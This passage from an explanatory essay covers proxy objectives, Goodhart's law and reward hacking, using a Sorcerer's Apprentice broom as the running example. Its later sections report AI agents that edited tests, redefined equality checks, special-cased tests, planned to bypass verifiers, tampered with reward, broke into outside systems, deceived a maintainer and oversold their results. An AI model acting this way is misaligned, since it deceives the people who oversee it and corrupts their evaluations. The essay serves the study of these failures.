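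- *Deceptive inflation*: $E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher. The evaluator overestimates the agent more, and it looks better than the best agent.
- *Overjustification*: $E^-$ and $J$ are both lower. The evaluator underestimates the agent less, but its work is worse.

They prove that at least one of these must occur if the agent that looks best is not the best one and the best one does not look best. The trained agent then has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best agent, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. It must therefore have a higher $E^+$, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower $E^-$, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator and that the training process has unlimited comparisons to learn from.

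Their examples involve an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. Suppose, using invented scores, that a working installation is worth 1, no attempt 0 and a failed installation −1. If the installation fails and the log shows the error, the user scores it −1. If the assistant discards the error message, the log is blank. A trusting user might think there is a 90% chance that the assistant attempted nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, and would therefore score the blank log −0.1. Hiding the error raises the apparent score by 0.9 while the real score stays at −1, which is deceptive inflation.

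With another program, a *successful* installation leaves the log blank. Suppose this quiet success is worth 1, but a suspicious user thinks there is only a 30% chance that a blank log means success, and otherwise assumes that the assistant did nothing. The blank log then looks worth 0.3. The assistant can instead produce a long log that proves success, but having to read it lowers the value by 0.2, to 0.8. This leads to overjustification, in which the assistant learns to produce the long log even though a quiet success would have been worth more.

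More trust doesn't necessarily help. If the user believes a blank log almost always means success, the assistant can do better by skipping the installation, because an attempt might produce an error message. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the agents switched from long logs to skipping the work as trust increased, at nearly the levels of trust the theory predicted.

The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent chooses its actions and reasoned perfectly, just as a broom that remembers hanging the picture would not become more confident on seeing it. Since that is unrealistic, Lang and colleagues tried telling the training process what a simulated evaluator believed on seeing each log. Ordinary training failed in all four of their test settings, while the adjusted version found the best behaviour in three, once by what they consider luck. In the fourth, the assistant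 still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors, so the user's choices cannot show that they value the two differently. With real people, someone would also have to find out what each evaluator believes.

They also suggest combining partial observations that are easy to make with some complete ones that take more effort. Suppose Mickey has one camera, each of the broom's actions lowers its score by 0.001, and on one randomly chosen evening in ten he looks into the cauldron and scores what he finds. The broom's best plan is then to pour three buckets and hang up the picture, which leaves a doubt of 0.0125. Without these inspections it would pour none. To stop it from hanging the picture, Mickey would have to inspect the cauldron on about half of evenings, or keep to one in ten and deduct 0.03 whenever he finds a picture. Both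 methods work only if the broom cannot predict when he will look.

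## Proxy objectives in general

A camera reading and an evaluator's opinion both stand in for the state of the cauldron. Mickey's score of 1 or 0 is also a stand-in, for everything he wants from the evening. Soares illustrates the gap by writing down part of the score that Mickey himself would use, which appears in MIRI's transcript:

$$U_{\text{human}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty} \\ -10 & \text{if the workshop floods} \\ +0.2 & \text{if it's funny} \\ -1{,}000{,}000 & \text{if someone dies} \\ & \text{and a whole lot more} \end{cases}$$

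The broom starts with a doubt of 0.1, so removing all of it gains 0.1 points. On Mickey's score, a plan that removes the doubt is still bad if it adds more than a 1% chance of a flood or more than a 1 in 10 million chance of a death, but the broom's score doesn't include either risk.

The transcript also quotes Stuart Russell's general description of this problem. If a system optimises a function of $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will often push the others to extremes, because it will give up any amount of an omitted variable for the smallest gain in an included one. The broom's score does not include the dryness of the floor, so the broom will soak the floor to gain a thousandth of a point. A system does not push every omitted variable to an extreme. The score also omits the colour of the walls, but the broom leaves it alone because repainting them would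 not help to fill the cauldron.

### What an omission can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned Russell's remark into theorems. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The robot's proxy includes only some of these attributes and always rises with each one it includes. All the attributes draw on a shared budget, so once the budget is spent, more of one means less of another. Each attribute $k$ has a lowest possible level $b_k$. The robot raises its proxy score step by step, and the score converges to the highest possible value.

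Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. Otherwise the robot could raise its score by taking a little more from an omitted attribute and using it to increase a listed one.

One version has two attributes, water in the cauldron ($w$) and dryness of the floor ($d$). Mickey's utility is $w + d$, but the proxy is $w$ alone. Neither attribute can fall below 0, and the budget is $w^2 + d^2 \leq 100$.

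| Water | Dryness | Mickey's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The proxy rises in every row of the table. Mickey gains at first, because he has plenty of dryness and little water, but he ends up worse off than he started. Someone who watched only the first half would conclude that it was a good proxy.

Mickey's loss is small here because the floor can only get so wet or so dry. The second theorem gives a condition under which the loss can be as large as you like. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. If that holds, then however bad an outcome you name, optimising any proxy with an omission leads to one at least as bad, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary. It tends to hold when each further unit of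 an attribute is worth less or takes more to produce than the one before.

The first theorem can apply to the broom even though its score is capped at 1, because every bucket still raises its expected score. If we count buckets as the listed attribute, the proxy always rises with that attribute, and the theorem predicts that the broom will make the floor as wet as it can.

The most important assumption is that the attributes share a budget. Where attributes don't compete, as with the colour of the walls, the theorem gives no reason to expect harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the harm. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain, though they admit this is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Alternatively, the person can keep changing the proxy. In the table, Mickey would ask for water until it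 reached 7.07 and then stop the broom. This works if the robot wastes nothing, doesn't interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy, and moves slowly enough for people to react. The last condition was Wiener's concern in 1960.

A score can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a little credit for a step towards the goal, as if the step were valuable in itself. Suppose Mickey gives 1 point for a full cauldron and 0.05 points for each minute that the broom holds a full bucket, because filling the bucket is a step towards filling the cauldron. If each filling takes one minute and the broom then has to wait 99 minutes until Mickey needs another, filling the cauldron averages 0.01 points a minute. Standing at the river with a full bucket earns 0.05 points a minute, so the broom stays there and never fills the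 cauldron.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The usual name for the trouble with proxies is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody leans on it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

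- *Regressional*: picking the option with the highest proxy also picks for error in the proxy. If the broom estimates the merits of a thousand plans and takes the one that looks best, it has probably overestimated that plan.
- *Extremal*: strong optimisation leads to conditions in which the proxy and the goal no longer go together. The number of buckets poured tracks the water in the cauldron until it reaches the brim. After that, it tracks the water on the floor.
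- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. A splashed floor often accompanies a full cauldron, because pouring causes both. A broom that splashes the floor on purpose fills nothing.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with a different aim games the proxy. A broom with the reading objective hangs a picture in front of Mickey's camera.

The causal form is easy to produce by accident when a machine learns its proxy from examples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this might happen with answers to questions. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a learned proxy may reward length, and optimising that proxy would then produce longer answers that are no better.

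These forms overlap. The picture is also a causal failure, since it changes the reading without changing the cauldron. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* is a reply to the blog post in which Garrabrant first proposed the list. It objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. I think the second objection has some force in the cauldron example, because the regressional form alone makes a broom overestimate its results but doesn't make it do anything terrible.

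### A score of 4 that is worth 2

*Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's original post, models the regressional form as a sum. The proxy $U$ is the true value $V$ plus an error $X$:

$$U = V + X$$

Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and normal (bell-shaped), with the same variance and an average of zero, so that a score of 0 marks an ordinary plan. The broom finds a plan that scores 4. Value and error are equally likely to have produced that 4, so on average each contributes half, and the plan's expected worth is 2. For normal variables with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$, the general formula is

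$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, u$$

As long as both estimates are equally noisy, the broom is still right to choose a plan that scores 4 over one that scores 3, even though the chosen plan will, on average, turn out worse than its score.

If the noise differs between plans, the broom can choose wrongly. Suppose the plan that scores 3 is familiar and its error has only a quarter of the variance of $V$. Its expected worth is 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4, which beats 2. A broom that corrects its scores with this formula picks the familiar plan. This is why *Embedded Agency* calls the regressional form the easiest to beat and gives Bayes' rule as the remedy. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the proxy works well until the system gets strong enough to leave the familiar range.

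### When pressure wastes effort and when it does harm

The normal curve makes very large errors extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how much this matters. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as $x$ grows, and light-tailed otherwise. Financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails.

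Suppose the true value is still normal with a standard deviation of 1, but errors above $x$ occur with probability $1/x^3$ when $x$ is large. A true value above 10 then occurs less than once in $10^{23}$ plans, while an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000. A plan that scores above 10 is therefore almost always an ordinary plan with a huge error.

| Plans that score above | Average worth, normal error | Average worth, heavy-tailed error |
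|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

Stricter selection keeps improving the chosen plans when the error is normally distributed, but when the error is heavy-tailed, it makes them worse, until they are no better than plans picked at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls these the weak and strong forms of the law. In the strong form, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the options with the highest scores.

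Even this strong form only wastes the effort, because the average worth falls back to zero and no further. The result can be worse than an ordinary plan only if the error is connected with the true value, as when every extra unit of water reduces dryness. The reassuring result for light tails also requires the error to be independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the errors are normally distributed and average zero at every true value, but only mediocre plans, with true values between −1 and 1, have any error. The highest-scoring plans are then mediocre ones, and their average worth tends to zero. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formal account that doesn't assume independence.

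Kwa and colleagues mainly studied a common safeguard for language models. Developers train the model to maximise a learned reward, but subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely it is than the original to produce each one. Suppose an error gives one output a reward of a million, and the original model produces that output once in a trillion times. If the trained model produces it once in 10,000 times, its average reward rises by 100, while the divergence is only about 0.0017. When errors are heavy-tailed, such a model can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small penalty and be no more useful than the original. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the two reward models they tested, though they could not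 search all possible outputs.

This cannot happen in the same way to Mickey's original broom, because a score between 0 and 1 cannot be off by a million. Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe, but add that the bound can itself be a misspecification. If a trading program's reward cannot fall below a fixed level, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward.

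### Why safe proxies are rare

Is there a proxy that no amount of optimisation can turn against its designer? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this idea an exact meaning. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

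$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy and the true reward are *unhackable*, and improving the proxy never lowers the true reward, though the true reward may stay the same.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

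The score can reverse Mickey's preferences when the broom can act at random. Suppose Mickey values a full cauldron at 1, a half-full one at 0.5 and an empty one at 0, but his score counts half-full as 0. When the outcomes are certain, the score never reverses his preferences, although it treats half-full and empty as equal. But if the broom must choose between a certain half-full cauldron and a gamble with a 10% chance of a full one and a 90% chance of an empty one, the gamble has the higher expected score (0.1 against 0), even though Mickey prefers the half-full cauldron (0.5 against 0.1).

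Skalse and colleagues prove that proxies are normally hackable. Across all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible doesn't change this result. But with a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, as with the robot that either cleans a room or doesn't.

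Under this definition, a reward written for one narrow task, such as filling a cauldron, can always conflict with broader human values. But Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only reversal involves a dishwashing robot that would have solved climate change by washing fewer dishes, so a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice.

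*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that, however small the permitted misspecification, some proxy within that limit is catastrophic. For Mickey, such a proxy might be a score that matches his wishes in almost every situation but is highest for a burnt valley. According to the paper, the proxy in the proof is not a natural one, and most natural proxies should be well aligned when the limit is strict.

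### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that designers choose a proxy by picturing ordinary behaviour and picking something that goes with success there. Their definition of a proxy therefore requires only that it have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward under a *base policy*, such as that of a typical human driver. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

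The broom's camera easily qualifies as a proxy. Suppose apprentices leave the cauldron full on 90% of evenings, and the camera has its usual 5% rate of false "full" readings. The correlation between the camera's reading and the cauldron's state is then 0.97. A broom that starts with an empty cauldron and hangs up the picture gets a "full" reading every time but never fills the cauldron. This is reward hacking because the broom does far worse than the apprentices.

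Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true gain over the base policy, with each gain measured in standard deviations ($\sigma$) under that policy:

$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. If one apprentice in 10,000 hangs up a picture and the broom always does, $\chi^2$ is 9,999. The picture raises the proxy by about 0.32 standard deviations, but the penalty is about 23, so a broom that maximises the right-hand side does not hang it up.

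Chi-squared is much more sensitive than KL divergence to rare actions that become common. For the output with a mistaken reward of a million, the KL divergence is 0.0017, but $\chi^2$ is about 10,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in several simulated environments. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better, for four of them.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Proxy with $\chi^2$ penalty | Trained on the true reward |
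|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left everyone on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The penalised results are encouraging, but they look somewhat better than a designer could expect in practice, because they use the penalty weight that worked best on the true reward, which a designer usually can't measure. The theorem also doesn't guarantee an improvement by itself, since its lower bound may be zero or negative.

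Later work builds on this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for a repaired proxy does at least as well as the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same framework to develop a training method based on robust optimisation, which plans for unfavourable cases.

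### Four names for related failures

Writers use several terms for these failures, not always consistently. The most useful distinctions are what the designer got wrong and whether the machine actually earns its reward.

| Term | What happens | Cauldron case | Does the broom earn its reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The system follows the letter of its instructions but not the intent | Told to fill "a cauldron", the broom fills a toy one | Yes, if the instruction is its score |
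| Reward hacking | Optimising a proxy reward leads to poor true performance | Paid per bucket, the broom scoops water out and pours it back | Yes |
| Tampering | The system corrupts the process that produces the reward | The broom hangs a picture in front of the camera | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one elsewhere | In training the cauldron always stood by the fireplace, so the broom pours water there after Mickey moves it | No |

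*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) uses the first definition. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and point out that the line between the two is vague. If the reward function can take a picture on the lens into account, it can give no points for it, and tampering becomes another failure to write the right reward.

Goal misgeneralisation needs a different remedy. Mickey's reward was correct, since a broom would have earned nothing for pouring water into the fireplace. Rewriting the reward would not help, but moving the cauldron around during training might.

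### The right objective and the endless pouring

All the results on proxies concern a gap between what the designer wants and what the machine maximises. They explain the picture on the camera well, since strong optimisation can raise the sensor's reading without filling the cauldron. They also explain why the broom does not avoid flooding the workshop, but not why it keeps pouring.

Suppose Mickey cares only about having a full cauldron. The broom's score then matches his wishes exactly, so the broom has no error to exploit and no omitted variable to sacrifice. But the argument for endless effort doesn't depend on a mismatch between the score and his wishes, so the broom still uses every bucket it has.

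This imaginary Mickey would have no complaint, but the real one also wants a dry floor, and the two problems make each other worse. Leaving the floor out of the score does little harm if the broom stops after six buckets, but a lot if it pours 60. If the score included Soares's 10-point penalty for a flood, a seventh bucket with even a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one would lose 0.001 points on average and gain only 0.0008, so the broom would put the bucket down.

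Arbital treats a limited goal, low impact and mild optimisation as complements, because each alone still allows a flood or endless effort.

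## What present AI systems do

Nobody has built the broom, but companies now run language models as *agents*, programs that carry out tasks by editing files, running commands and searching the web. When an agent's user is unhappy with the result, the reason may have nothing to do with residual doubt or tampering. If Mickey comes home and dislikes what the broom has done, there are at least four possible explanations:

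- *Excessive effort*: the broom kept pouring into a full cauldron, or took measures that Mickey would never have accepted.
- *A faked check*: it made the camera report "full" over a cauldron that wasn't.
- *A mistaken belief*: it filled the bathtub, which it took for the cauldron.
- *An ambiguous instruction*: Mickey said "use as much water as you like", and the broom did.

Experimenters can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. Clearer wording should remove a misunderstanding, and giving the agent the correct facts should remove a factual mistake. If the agent still misbehaves with both changes, the remaining explanations are excessive effort or a faked check.

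### Faked checks

In 2017 researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball while a person judged its attempts. The hand learned to hover in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp to the person judging. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a survey for MIRI, says that the simple algorithms of that period found such tricks more or less by accident, and that training then reinforced them. The agents in the tomato garden probably found their bucket the same way.

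Language models can fake more complicated checks. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that recent models were cheating on its tests. One of them was OpenAI's o3, which altered the function that told the scoring program the time. METR also varied the wording of the instructions, and Rogero reprints the results:

| Added to the instructions | Runs with reward hacking |
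|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to keep to the approach that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request, with "reward hack" in place of "cheat" | 70% |
| A plea to take no shortcuts, since the results will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

Ambiguous instructions do not explain these runs well, because "please do not cheat" did not change the rate. The smaller differences between the rows may mean nothing, since a gap of ten points could be chance unless METR ran each version well over a hundred times. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a smaller test with different scenarios, also found that o3 cheated more than the other models tested, often after being told not to.

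### Tests that only a cheat can pass

It is often hard to tell whether a program passed its tests without cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using tasks that can be passed only by cheating. The tasks are short programming problems from the LiveCodeBench collection and faults in real software from SWE-bench, with the tests changed to contradict the written instructions. One problem is to write a function that counts certain whole numbers. For one input the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3.

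In a second version, Zhong and colleagues kept the original test and added a copy with a different expected answer, so the two contradicted each other. The agents had up to ten attempts and could read and edit the test files, though their instructions prohibited changing the tests. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the short problems with one wrong answer.

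The agents' tricks correspond to the points between the cauldron and its score where the broom could interfere. Some agents edited the tests, which is like changing Mickey's scoring rule. Others redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true, like rewiring the camera to always send "full". Others wrote programs that recognised the test, or counted how often it had called them, and returned the answer needed to pass, which is like putting a picture of a full cauldron in front of the lens. Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks.

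On the short problems, the prompt's wording greatly affected how often models cheated. With a loose prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the problems with contradictory tests. With a strict prompt to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, it cheated on 1%. The same change cut o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt was an instruction to follow the specification *and* pass all tests, which is impossible here, so an agent that passed them had at least obeyed half of it. Much of GPT-5's cheating on these problems therefore looks like a response to ambiguity.

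That explanation fails for the larger tasks. GPT-5's 54% rate came from the strict prompt, and a looser prompt raised it only to 66%. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

An agent that maximised its chance of passing the tests would never flag a task, because flagging it does not pass the tests. GPT-5 seems to have cheated mainly when the alternative was to keep failing. Repeated failure also made cheating a little more common. Across all the models, allowing several attempts raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38% on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks.

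Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but also somewhat lowered performance on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only helped most with agents that relied on editing them to cheat. Language models that monitored the agents caught 86 to 89% of cheating on the short problems, but only 42 to 65% on the larger ones.

### A measurement that depends on the cheating

Tests are also sensors for the people who run them. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

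Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* and the trade publication R&D World give the resulting estimates:

| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the three robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a long time horizon. Counting the cheating attempts as failures is safer for measuring how much honest work the model does, but it may understate what the model could do, since a run that ended in a cheat doesn't show whether an honest attempt would have succeeded.

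More capable models do not always cheat more. Rogero finds the results mixed. In ImpossibleBench, newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports hack rates of 37.5% and 20% for that model in two versions of a test with impossible coding problems, the lowest of the models compared. These rates can't be compared with GPT-5's 54%, which came from a test with different tasks.

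Several other cases from 2026 show how much the explanation depends on what the user wanted. Rogero collects them from METR, Anthropic, the coding-tool company Cursor, and Qwen, Alibaba's AI team.

| Reported by | What happened | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early set of tasks, partly by going after the grading material | Faked check |
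| Anthropic | In a web-research test, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and looked for the answers, with 2 successes and 16 failures | Faked check, or an ambiguous instruction |
| Cursor | An AI auditor judged that 63% of Opus 4.8's successful software repairs came from finding a known solution | Ambiguous instruction |
| Qwen | After the team blocked some routes to a code-sharing site, agents tried other commands | Excessive effort in support of a faked check |

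The software repairs are the least worrying, because a developer with a broken program may be happy for the agent to find someone else's fix. A test designer, however, wants to know whether the agent can work out a fix itself. An instruction that forbids searching would make clear which of these is wanted.

### Do trained models pursue the score?

These cases bear on Turner's claim that reinforcement learning does not usually produce agents that want their reward. Some behavior of present models fits his account well. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced this to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Training strengthened the habit, and OpenAI then trained new models on the outputs. Nothing suggests that the models mentioned goblins *in order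 to* earn reward, and the habit carried over to conversations where there was no reward.

Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis of an honest mistake. OpenAI and the research group Apollo tested whether o3 would follow human instructions or satisfy a grading program when the two conflicted. Rogero reports that it strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. In some chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers, OpenAI models explicitly stated a plan to bypass a check, for instance "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

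In November 2025, Anthropic studied the wider consequences of learning to cheat in training. According to Rogero, a model that learned to cheat became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. *Inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, worked better. The model then practises following instructions while it cheats. Why this works is poorly understood, and other researchers have found gaps in the method.

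*Shallow Beliefs (2026)* tested whether training a model on documents could replace such prompts. The researchers trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then rewarded it for passing incorrect tests on 103 coding problems. The documents did not protect the model against broader misbehaviour.

The most direct test of Turner's claim is Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers trained a large model on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulations of recent security incidents, the model attacked outside systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it did so even though its instructions had put those systems off limits and it had already described them as real, so an ambiguous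 instruction or a mistaken belief is unlikely to explain that attack. Before this training, the model never made such an attack.

The model would also tamper with its own reward function, which nearly fits Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. So reinforcement learning can produce one, at least if much of the training rewards cheating. Qi and colleagues think their experiment plausibly resembles a real training run by a company that made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

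Cohen and colleagues expected an agent that would seize its reward signal and defend it for as long as it could, but Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or of interest in reward beyond the current task. The model appeared well behaved when it had no clear grader to satisfy, which Qi and colleagues warn makes its reward-seeking hard to detect with ordinary tests. The broom's reading objective is similarly hard to detect before the broom has a picture.

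In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they inferred that the agents broke in to understand how the test's scorer worked. Early commentary had assumed that the agents were looking for the answers.

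### Working on past the target

None of these cases shows what the five-premise argument describes, a broom that keeps pouring into a full cauldron because it cannot be certain the cauldron is full. Most of the agents went to extremes because they had not succeeded, and Rogero notes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck.

Some of these agents did more than anyone had asked. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026) compares the year's incidents to the broom in Goethe's poem. Its examples include ten cases, documented by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which AI systems took unapproved actions on the internet during tests. In one, Anthropic's Mythos tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The resemblance is loose, though, because the broom does exactly what the apprentice ordered, but far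 too much of it.

A much simpler experiment offers a closer parallel. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep a quantity near a target, as a body keeps its temperature steady. At each of 100 steps, the model saw the current level and its reward, then chose how much to consume. Random changes also pushed the level up or down. The reward was highest at the target, and too much was as bad as too little. Each model ran each task ten times.

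With one quantity, both models largely kept to the target. With two, they often began well, then drove one of them far above its target and neglected the other. In one trial GPT-4o mini had overshot the target for the second quantity by 287 units after 28 steps, and it went on consuming:

| Step | Amount consumed | Units above the target |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10 | 298 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 32 | 20 | 327 |
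| 33 | 25 | 354 |
| 97 | 315 | 10,342 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

This looks like a runaway maximiser, but residual doubt about whether the target has been reached cannot be the reason. The broom adds extra buckets because they raise its expected score. But GPT-4o mini was shown that it was far above the target, and every further unit lowered its reward.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations. One is that models fall back on maximising when they are confused, because reinforcement learning so often rewards more of everything. Another is *self-imitation*, in which a model continues the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following the instructions. The amounts in the table fit self-imitation better. Maximising does not explain why they rise in fives, while 10, 15, 20, 25 is an obvious series for a text predictor to continue. An experimenter could test this by hiding the model's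 earlier choices and showing it only the current levels. If the runaway stopped, the pattern was probably the cause.

A third explanation is that the models combine goals by simply adding them up. In another task, two quantities had no upper limit, but each further unit was worth less than the one before, and the model could take at most ten units per step in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku was soon taking all ten from the first quantity, and it ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. If each total were worth its square root, a rule invented here for illustration, this result would be worth about 45, and an even split of the same 1,230 units would be worth almost 50. A model that simply adds up units would value the two results equally and have no reason to balance the quantities. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that training teaches models to add in this way. A hint to keep a balance improved performance,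 though some trials still went wrong.

The LessWrong post *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, also reports that in one trial a model neglected both quantities. In a task about harvesting a resource that grows back, one model took too much and the other too little. A shared drive to maximise would not explain taking too little. Both models date from 2024 and are small by present standards, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment before applying its results to the agents of 2026.

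### Stopping too soon and getting things wrong

Many agents have the opposite fault to the broom's. Transluce, a group that studies AI behaviour, looked for misconduct in records of real coding sessions. Rogero reports that it found high rates of two kinds: weakening people's means of reviewing the work, and "overselling", or giving a false account of success. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a severe case.

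A broom that overstated its work would pour one bucket, skip the inspection and report that the cauldron was full. It would have no trouble stopping, because reporting success takes less work than filling the cauldron. But an unchecked claim can also be an honest mistake. To tell whether it was, an investigator needs evidence of whether the agent had seen a failure before it reported success.

Language models often make plain mistakes in long tasks. Pihlakas and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models run a vending machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that collapsed. In some of these, the model misread the delivery schedule or forgot what it had ordered. In others, it fell into "meltdown" loops. A model that keeps acting as if a delivery has arrived when it hasn't may look obsessive, but it may only have lost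 track of the facts.

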